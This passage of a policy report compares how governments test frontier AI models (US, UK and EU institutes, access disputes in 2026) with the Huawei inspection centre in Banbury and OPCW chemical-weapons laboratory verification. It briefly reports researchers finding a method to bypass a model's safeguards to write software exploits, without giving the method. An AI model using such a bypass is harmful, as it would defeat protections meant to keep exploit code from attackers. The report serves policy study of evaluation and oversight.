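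The centre's budget is small for the work. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but wouldn't require developers to share anything with it.

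### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and SEC chairman in Trump's first term, heads the force. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

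The Force does not appear to test models itself. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Counted from the announcement, that period would end in early February 2027. Its charter also has it review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, Reuters) reports that within a week of its launch, the Force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The legal basis for that requirement is unclear.

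Its importance for testing will therefore depend on whether it recommends strengthening CAISSI or leaving testing to companies and the outside evaluators they choose. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* what role government testing has if developers are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that putting intelligence and Pentagon officials in charge treats model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

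### Britain tests American models without a right to them

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Most of the models relevant to its work come from American companies. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before their release. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute, and none to CAISI, in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. That suggests the British institute does good work, although CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that nobody was allowed to publish.

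No law gives the institute access to these models. It has no direct regulatory powers and relies on agreements with developers, such as one Microsoft announced in May (Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was preparing amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the amendments apply to companies that run critical infrastructure, so they would not give the institute a right to test an American model.

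#### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive. It had to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees (Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers.

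The cause was a method Amazon researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, which let them look for flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without it. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that American agencies, the British institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model before its launch and found no universal way to defeat the safeguards. This didn't prove that the safeguards were good enough, but the episode shows that a favourable evaluation gives a developer little protection when no rule defines how much weight the result carries.

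The government eased the restrictions in stages and lifted most of them after about three weeks. By then, Anthropic had blocked most uses of Amazon's method and promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a statement by Lutnick that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. For those weeks, the United States in effect had an approved evaluation, since the release depended on the government's verdict, but it had no published standard that another developer could have prepared for.

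As worded, the order applied to British evaluators. It covered every foreign national, with no exception for allies or safety testing, and Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption (Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). The practical effect on the institute is less certain. It had tested Fable 5 before the launch, and it is unclear whether it had to stop a separate test. It later reported on Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its own tests, so it can't have been shut out of that model altogether.

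Britain's larger worry was what might happen next. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to the directive. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) compares Britain's dependence on American AI with Trident, its nuclear deterrent, which needs American technical and political support. The comparison seems fair, except that a long-standing defence arrangement gives Britain more warning than an order sent on a Friday evening.

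#### The September request and its reversal

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this but had no confirmation. Anthropic reportedly gave the institute no explanation.

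Better evidence of American involvement emerged three weeks later. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

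Reuters and Politico described this as a request, though some British reports later called it a ban or an order. The companies apparently complied. Anthropic had seen in June what the government could do, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse. The episode also shows a weakness of voluntary access. When a developer says nothing, the evaluator can't tell whether the company is hiding a problem, protecting a secret or following a government's wishes.

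Washington had reversed the request by October 11, after Narayan lobbied against it. He confirmed the next day that the institute could again test the latest models before release. Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

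Britain and the United States share intelligence, and since 2024 they have had an agreement to develop tests together. If the US government still wanted to see the models first, it would presumably be much more reluctant to let a rival test them. The dispute was also about access rather than results, so the British institute could have lost access to the models even if it had done everything right. No US officials publicly called it incompetent or dishonest.

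Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree common principles and standards for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The institute's technical record would help. But the institute depends on American permission for access to new AI models, so a Chinese negotiator could ask what Britain would do if Washington objected to a finding.

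### The European Union can require access

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. Developers must evaluate such models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the law by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

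#### What the Code asks of outside evaluators

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models, keep their systems secure, and protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, five times what SecureBio got with Astra. It also forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. FrontierMath had no written promise of this kind.

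There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe to an earlier one.** The developer has to compare it with a model that has already been through a full risk assessment, or that was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must do no better on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other known reason to think it riskier.
- **The developer can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

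The similarity exception looks reasonable. It spares developers from repeating the whole process for a smaller or cheaper model, and a new flagship model will rarely qualify because it usually scores higher. The search exception is more worrying because a developer that offers poor terms might find no qualified evaluator willing to do the work. The Code requires a developer to explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator, so the Office could notice if a developer never finds one.

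The developer still chooses its evaluator under the Code, as in Illinois and California. Europe differs from those states mainly in that a public body can retest the model.

#### What the Commission can do itself

The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by sending the Office a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts, who must be independent of any AI developer, to do the testing. It can require access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code.

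These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2, 2026. It can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation. The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

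The Commission has also hired outside help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work, divided among subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. METR already has a contract with the AI Office. If METR tested a model at a developer's invitation and the Commission later wanted that test checked, METR could have a conflict of interest, so the Commission would do better to have someone else check it.

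European law reaches American developers because they want European customers. It is much weaker against a model that a company uses only internally or releases only elsewhere. It could also conflict with American law. If the Commission demanded access to a model while an order like the one in June barred foreigners from using it, the developer would have to break one of the laws or withdraw from Europe. The Commission objected in June that security measures should not discriminate against partners, but its power to fine a developer doesn't let it overrule the Commerce Department.

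### What happened when institutes tested together

The international network of institutes, now called NAAIMES, has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. Members have run three joint exercises, mostly to learn how to test together.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
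| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text |
| February 2025 | The other nine members, without the United States | Two models with public weights, on more than 6,000 harmful or risky prompts in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine | Agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

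In the 2024 pilot, the three institutes found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. They all tested the same public model, so none of the variation in results came from one country having better access.

In the language exercise, safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. People and another AI model both graded the answers, and they sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. Since different teams covered different languages, a gap between, say, Korean and French could come from the model, the translation or the graders. The exercise was useful for improving tests, but it doesn't show how closely two institutes would agree if each tested the same thing separately. The agent exercise focused even more on method because testing agents was so new.

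The American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1, carried out before its release in December 2024, is a better guide to disagreement. The two institutes used different hacking challenges. On the Americans' 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models they tried solved 35%. The British had 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level they call "apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best other model solved 46%.

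o1 was better at hacking than any earlier model on the American test, but not on the British one. Chance may explain part of the difference, since ten percentage points on the American test is only four challenges. The two institutes also used different questions, and neither had made an obvious mistake. A law blocking any model better at hacking than those already released would have stopped o1 based on the American result but allowed it based on the British one.

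The network's guidance on automated testing should make such differences smaller and easier to explain, but it does not commit a member to act on another's findings. No member has formally agreed to accept another's evaluation in place of its own. The institutes lack the common standard and shared accreditation that let the CPSC accept foreign laboratories' tests of toys.

Mutual recognition could start with two institutes agreeing to accept each other's scores on a fixed set of questions, using the same model settings and graders. Each would still judge for itself whether the model was safe to release. They could try this first on a model with public weights, which either institute could retest if it had doubts. This would save little time at first, but they would learn how often their results differ before anything important depended on those results.

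## Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain: a rival power's company under inspection

Britain's AI Security Institute mostly tests models from an allied country. But Britain also spent years inspecting the products of Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment ran in British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the inspection centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and paid its staff, who still found hundreds of faults. An official board published the main findings. In 2020 the government banned Huawei from 5G networks, only partly because of those faults.

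### Why Britain accepted a centre that Huawei owned

BT, which runs much of Britain's telecoms network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying part of a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005, but officials didn't tell ministers until 2006. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), officials knew the government had powers to intervene but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences of using them would be too serious.

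By 2010 other operators were buying from Huawei too, so the government looked for a way to accept the equipment. It suggested that Huawei set up a centre to search its own products for weaknesses, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November. Huawei had a good commercial reason to agree, since Britain's approval might help it win over governments that were more suspicious.

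The centre started slowly. Huawei did not begin releasing all the code the inspectors needed until March 2012, and in 2013 two of the five operators that used Huawei's equipment were still not using the centre. The parliamentary committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. When the committee learned that Huawei ran it, the committee called this a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

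GCHQ disagreed. Huawei's own employees could use its internal database of known defects, but Huawei almost never let outsiders see it. GCHQ also thought outside contractors had too little influence on a large company. The committee replied that better engineering would not protect Britain from weaknesses planted deliberately. It also saw no commercial reason for Huawei to keep the database from GCHQ.

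The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, sided with GCHQ in December 2013 and recommended keeping the centre's staff inside Huawei but giving other people more control over them. His review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), found that Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone it didn't employ. Taxpayers might also become liable for losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. Embedded evaluators at AI developers face a similar trade-off between access and independence.

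### Who controlled the inspectors

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose which products to inspect | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, part of GCHQ), with the operators and HCSEC |
| Inspect them | HCSEC's staff, whom Huawei employed |
| Pay for the inspections | Huawei |
| Select senior staff | GCHQ, in consultation with Huawei |
| Check the inspectors' skill | GCHQ and later the NCSC |
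| Check their independence | Ernst & Young, paid by the government |
| Publish the findings | An oversight board |
| Act on the findings | Huawei, the operators and ministers |

Huawei paid the centre's staff, but they needed the security clearance that the British government requires for members of its intelligence services. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) mentions three recruits who failed the vetting and had to leave.

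The oversight board began work in 2014. Ciaran Martin, who also headed the NCSC, chaired it until 2020, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chairman. Other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. All the members, including Huawei's executives, agreed to the board's critical reports of 2018 and 2019.

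Ernst & Young's yearly audit checked only whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre through budgets, hiring, procurement or the supply of code. It did not judge whether the inspections were any good, or whether a company-owned centre was a sensible idea. Its findings were mostly minor, such as four late deliveries of hardware.

The centre's director ran its finances and staff independently of Huawei, but only under a letter of authority that Huawei had to renew. The letter expired on December 20, 2020 without a replacement, and Huawei later issued a new one, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

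The reporting rules gave Huawei less control. From 2012 the centre sent each finding to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In 2019 it found a problem so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect its networks first (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, 2020). An evaluator that can keep a finding from its parent company has a good deal of practical independence, whoever pays it. Irregular, by comparison, waited for its clients before telling the public about its error.

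### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later, the board could give "only limited assurance" that they were.

Two problems led to the change in 2018. The centre couldn't show that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Some products also relied on another company's software, some of it security-critical, whose existing long-term support would end in 2020. Huawei often planned to support the products for longer than that. An operator could therefore have working equipment with newly discovered security holes that nobody was fixing.

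The 2019 report was harsher. In 2018 the centre had completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives examples from the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network:

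- An early version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free component that encrypts data, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.
- About 11% of direct calls to functions that copy data in memory used unsafe variants. These don't check whether the data fits, so an attacker may be able to send too much and overwrite something else.
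- Some code gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name. Anyone who searched for the forbidden names would have missed it.

The board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Poor engineering is still dangerous, because any attacker who finds a flaw can use it, including one with no connection to China.

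### How to show that two pieces of software match

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the file the equipment runs, which is much harder to read. The inspectors in Banbury mainly needed the source code, but British networks ran binaries Huawei had built in China. If the binaries didn't match the source code, the centre could have approved one program while operators installed another.

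The centre's solution, called binary equivalence, works roughly like this:

1. Huawei supplies the source code and the tools needed to build the product.
2. The centre builds its own binary from them.
3. It compares this with the binary that Huawei has released to customers, and explains any differences.
4. It checks that the binary installed in the network is the same one.

The two binaries don't have to be identical, since some differences, such as the recorded build time, are harmless. But Huawei's methods were too disorderly for even this looser test. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, many tools were out of date, and some tools could turn the same source code into different binaries. A mismatch could therefore be accidental, but the same disorder would have made a deliberate change harder to notice.

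Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the inspectors only part of the code it stored. It sent everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

Huawei and the centre tried the method on four products. By mid-2018 they could build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, repeatedly from source, but no British operator could install that version because it didn't work with other software already in use. The board had hoped to cover all products by mid-2020. In 2019 it called this impractical at any useful scale until Huawei rebuilt its whole process.

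The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. This was progress, but the NCSC doubted it would last, because each match had taken a special project and was not a product of Huawei's normal software process. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators that year, and the centre had to analyse each version. Huawei claimed all five came from one global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on inspections in other countries.

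Matching also does not show whether the code is any good, as the board made clear. Because of both problems, the board gave only "limited assurance". It gave even that much only because the inspectors by then understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well. It expected the risk from new products to be harder to manage.

### Huawei's response

Huawei didn't dispute the findings in public. After the 2018 report, a spokesman quoted by Computer Weekly said the company was grateful for the feedback and committed to addressing the issues. But in 2016 it had privately rejected an earlier report by the centre on many of the same faults.

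Later in 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board welcomed the money but described it as an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". When the board asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station, Huawei sent a document that mostly described its existing processes. Huawei got four more weeks but made no substantive progress.

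Guo Ping, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, had a better argument. He said Huawei had opened its source code for testing and hoped other suppliers would follow, according to the South China Morning Post. No rival had a comparable centre in Britain, so the public reports could not show whether Ericsson's or Nokia's code was better. The NCSC did judge Huawei against good industry practice and found it fell well short. But a company that lets inspectors publish its faults can easily look worse than one that keeps its code closed, which gives other companies a reason not to volunteer for inspection.

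### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply a limited share of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. It already knew about the defects, and made the centre's continued work one of the conditions. Six months later it reversed the decision. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after December 31, 2020, and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

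In between, in May 2020, the United States had tightened its sanctions by restricting foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei would have to find other components, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some products. The concern was reasonable, because Huawei had already begun to replace American parts in 2019, and a first look at the modified products suggested that the inspectors would have to do much more work on hardware and might be able to approve fewer products as a result. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the NCSC's new advice suggested that the sanctions made Huawei's continued role in 5G too risky.

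The technical argument was also politically convenient. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) describes the ban as giving in to pressure from the United States and from many MPs in the governing Conservative Party. The oversight board had no input into the decision. The technical and political explanations are probably both partly right, since the sanctions did make inspection harder, and the United States, which wanted Huawei out, had imposed them.

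The long deadline suggests the government didn't consider the installed equipment an emergency. BT and Vodafone had warned that removal would take at least five years (ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*). The ban on purchases alone would delay Britain's 5G networks by a year (BBC's *Huawei 5G kit must be removed from UK by 2027*). Huawei's British spokesman said the ban would "push up bills and deepen the digital divide" (Telecoms Tech News, 2020). China opposed the ban and accused Britain of politicising commercial and technological issues (WorldECR, 2020). In October 2022 the government set out the ban in legal notices to 35 telecoms companies and kept the 2027 deadline.

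The sanctions also hit the centre, which was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and so ended up on the American list of restricted companies. This delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, because they saw no other way to keep it running. The American government, which had no role in the arrangement, had nearly stopped inspections that Britain and Huawei had agreed on.

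### What the inspections changed

The centre made British networks safer. In 2019 it found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment, and the NCSC made Huawei rewrite the code that caused them. Huawei's first repair introduced another major fault, which the inspectors also caught. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, and only a quarter of the circuit boards affected by the ageing software still needed work.

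The inspectors could get Huawei to fix the faults they found, but had much less influence over how the company made software. The 2021 report found no overall improvement in quality during 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

The inspectors couldn't prove that Huawei's equipment contained no deliberate weakness. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that the equipment had over a million lines of code and that nobody could be sure of finding everything. A skilled programmer can make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, and the centre found plenty of mistakes. Even a perfect inspection would not have shown what Beijing might order Huawei to put in a future update.

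Britain's work did not persuade its allies either. The United States and Australia shared intelligence with Britain and could read the board's reports, but they still kept Huawei out of important networks. Their main objection was to the Chinese state's possible influence over the company, so they could exclude it without doubting the inspectors' competence.

### Microsoft and Kaspersky opened their code to governments

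Microsoft and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tried a cheaper approach, letting foreign officials read source code in a room run by the company. Microsoft began offering governments, including China's and Russia's, access to Windows code in 2003. It opened its first dedicated transparency centre in 2014 and one in Beijing in 2016. China kept using Windows widely while trying to replace it with Chinese software in government offices. Access to the code may have helped Microsoft stay in the market, but China still wanted to rely on its own suppliers.

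In September 2017 the United States ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The next year the company opened a centre in Zurich where visitors could review its source code and build the software themselves to check that it matched the released version. It also moved some customers' data to Switzerland.

This didn't save Kaspersky's position. Germany's cyber security agency warned against its antivirus software in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned new sales to Americans and, from the end of September, updates. It was concerned that Moscow could compel Kaspersky to hand over data or misuse its access to customers' computers. Antivirus software needs deep access to a machine and frequent updates, so passing an inspection gives limited protection against a later order from Moscow. Kaspersky offered to let outsiders verify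 its products, but the department decided that no such measures would be enough.

### Is the AI model in use the one that passed?

AI evaluators face the same matching problem, because a developer could submit one model for testing and give customers another. Part of the problem is easier to solve than it was with Huawei, because a model's weights are a file. An evaluator with access to both copies can compare their fingerprints without rebuilding anything.

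Getting that access is harder for frontier models. Huawei's software ran on equipment that British operators owned, so they could check what they had installed. Most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, and customers see only the answers. Cryptographic proofs might eventually show which model produced an answer. Until then, an evaluator could at least buy ordinary accounts, repeat some of its questions without warning, and see whether the service behaves like the model it tested. This would catch a large difference, but probably not one that appears only in rare situations.

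Matching weights would not be enough either, because developers often change the instructions, safeguards and tools around a model. If a developer sells several configurations, evaluators who test one learn only a limited amount about the rest, as the centre found with Huawei's five base stations.

A perfect match would be less useful to an AI evaluator than it was to the inspectors in Banbury, who could read the source code and see why it was unsafe. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in this way. The evaluator would know that customers had the tested model, but would still depend on how well the test covered its behaviour.

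More encouragingly, the centre shows that a company can own and pay for its own inspectorate and still get a harsh report, if someone else vets the inspectors, chooses what they examine and publishes the results. A government that wanted to admit a foreign AI developer could ask for a similar centre. The developer would take a bigger risk than Huawei did, because anyone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it, whereas a thief with Huawei's source code would still have needed factories to make base stations.

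## Chemical weapons laboratories: sharing tests among rival states

Britain inspected Huawei's equipment largely on its own, and its allies reached their own conclusions about the company. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, instead divides its tests among states that distrust each other. When an inspection sample needs outside analysis, the OPCW sends it to national laboratories it has approved. These include defence laboratories in China, Russia and Iran, as well as Porton Down in Britain and Lawrence Livermore in the United States.

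### How a laboratory gets approved

Any laboratory in a member state can apply. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a preliminary test for beginners and a training programme that pairs them with an experienced laboratory. To become "designated", the OPCW's word for approved, a laboratory needs accreditation from an internationally recognised body for analysing chemical warfare agents and must do well in three OPCW proficiency tests in a row. Environmental samples, such as soil and water, and biomedical samples, such as blood, have separate designations and tests.

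In a proficiency test, the organisers add chemicals to samples without telling the participants which ones. A laboratory succeeds by earning three A grades in a row, or two As and a B. A designated laboratory normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or remove it from the list, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. The United States, China and Russia have two each. Four of the 29 were suspended. The OPCW didn't name them, but only four laboratories had recent grades too low to meet its rule, and they are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Three of those countries are American allies, while the Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories all had grades that met it. So the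 grades seem to depend more on laboratory work than on alliances.

OPCW (2026) gives the results of the latest environmental test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. Participants had to find seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which mustard gas leaves behind when it breaks down.

| Grade | What the laboratory did | Regular participants |
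|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all seven, with enough data for each | 12 |
| B | Identified six with enough data | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 3 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 2 |

Both Russian and both Chinese laboratories got an A, as did Iran's, Porton Down and Livermore. Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because it didn't supply enough data to support any of them. A laboratory that learned the answers in advance would therefore have to do the chemistry anyway or forge convincing data. Participants had two weeks to comment on their grades. Any laboratory that made a mistake has to explain the cause, and what it has done about it, before it can enter the next test.

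The samples can be fairly ordinary. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes an earlier round in which Livermore had 15 days to analyse six samples, three of them hand sanitiser. Livermore got an A for the eleventh year running, but in 2023 it got a B.

Rivals also help to run each other's tests. For the 2026 biomedical test, OPCW (2025) announced that Britain's Porton Down laboratory would help to prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory would help to evaluate the results. Neither laboratory would have much opportunity to embarrass the other.

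### What happens to one sample

In 2003 the OPCW rehearsed the whole process with a sample from Singapore, which it sent to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes the journey in detail. A sample goes through roughly these steps:

1. At a factory, staff usually take the sample while inspectors watch. After a suspected attack, the inspectors take it themselves.
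2. The inspectors usually split the sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, test two on the spot, and set aside five for outside laboratories.
3. They seal the portions in a container that shows any tampering. An escort takes it to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands, which checks the seals and the weights.
4. The OPCW's laboratory prepares a control sample, to which it adds a known chemical, and a blank, which contains no banned chemical. It makes both look just like the real sample and leaves the vials unmarked, so that the outside laboratories can't tell which is which.
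5. The OPCW's head, the director-general, chooses at least two designated laboratories. Each gets a real sample, a control and a blank.
6. The laboratories analyse all the vials and report to the director-general. The OPCW's laboratory then compares their results for each vial.

In the exercise, all three laboratories identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank, and found the same banned chemical in the main sample. One laboratory found a second banned chemical after concentrating the sample, so even good laboratories can get different results when one does more than the instructions require. AI evaluators have the same problem, because those who try harder to elicit a model's capabilities may find some that others miss.

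Transport caused most of the trouble. Bad weather held up one container overnight in an English port, and a late airport clearance delayed another by three days. Any pilot could also refuse to carry the samples.

The process can still be quick in an urgent case. *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg, 2014) gives the dates for the testing that followed the August 2013 attack near Damascus. The samples reached the OPCW's laboratory late on August 30. Four outside laboratories sent preliminary results between September 8 and 10, and on September 13 the United Nations team reported that the attackers had used sarin, a nerve agent.

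### Why no single laboratory has to be trusted

Suppose a government wants its laboratory to hide a nerve agent. If the laboratory reports that every vial is clean, it fails on the control. It has to report only the real sample as clean, but two vials contain suspicious chemicals and it doesn't know which is the control. With no other clue, it will guess wrong half the time. If the OPCW sent three controls with different chemicals, the laboratory would guess wrong three quarters of the time. Even if it guessed right, its report would contradict the other laboratory's.

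A laboratory that wants to falsely report an attack has a similar problem. If it claims to have found a nerve agent in every vial, it will be wrong about the blank. If it correctly guesses which vial holds the real sample and reports a nerve agent only there, the other laboratory still won't find the chemical.

After a well-known attack, newspapers may already have named the suspected chemical, so a dishonest laboratory could easily spot the real sample. The unmarked vials then protect mainly against mistakes, and the second laboratory has to protect against lies. Two laboratories from allied countries might have the same reason to lie, so it matters who chooses them.

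The OPCW chooses which laboratories test the samples, prepares the controls and compares the results. States therefore don't need to trust each other's laboratories very much, but they do need to trust the OPCW. This is easier than trusting a rival because all the members own the organisation together, though a state that expects to be outvoted may not see much difference.

The US Senate approved the treaty on the condition that no sample taken on American soil may leave the country for analysis. With two designated laboratories, the United States could in principle have a sample tested twice within the country. Russia or China would then have to trust two American laboratories to report on an American factory, and would lose much of the protection the network is supposed to give them.

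### The Salisbury poisoning

On March 4, 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer, Nick Bailey, also fell ill. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to check British scientists' identification of the nerve agent.

An OPCW team took blood from all three patients after checking their identity documents. It also collected samples from contaminated places and took portions of the samples British officials had collected. According to the UK delegation to the OPCW, two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others the biomedical ones, and all four found the nerve agent.

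The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity. The OPCW named the chemical only in a classified report available to every member state. The summary contains no finding about who made or used the chemical.

#### The claim about the Swiss laboratory

Two days after the summary appeared, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have confidential information from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. He said the samples contained BZ, which incapacitates people, and a substance used to make it (Los Angeles Times, 2018). He added that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals but that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. RFE/RL reports that he cited a document from the laboratory dated March 27.

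The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on April 18 in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the substance, known as 3Q, was in the control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Two laboratories had found and reported it, as they were supposed to. It had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

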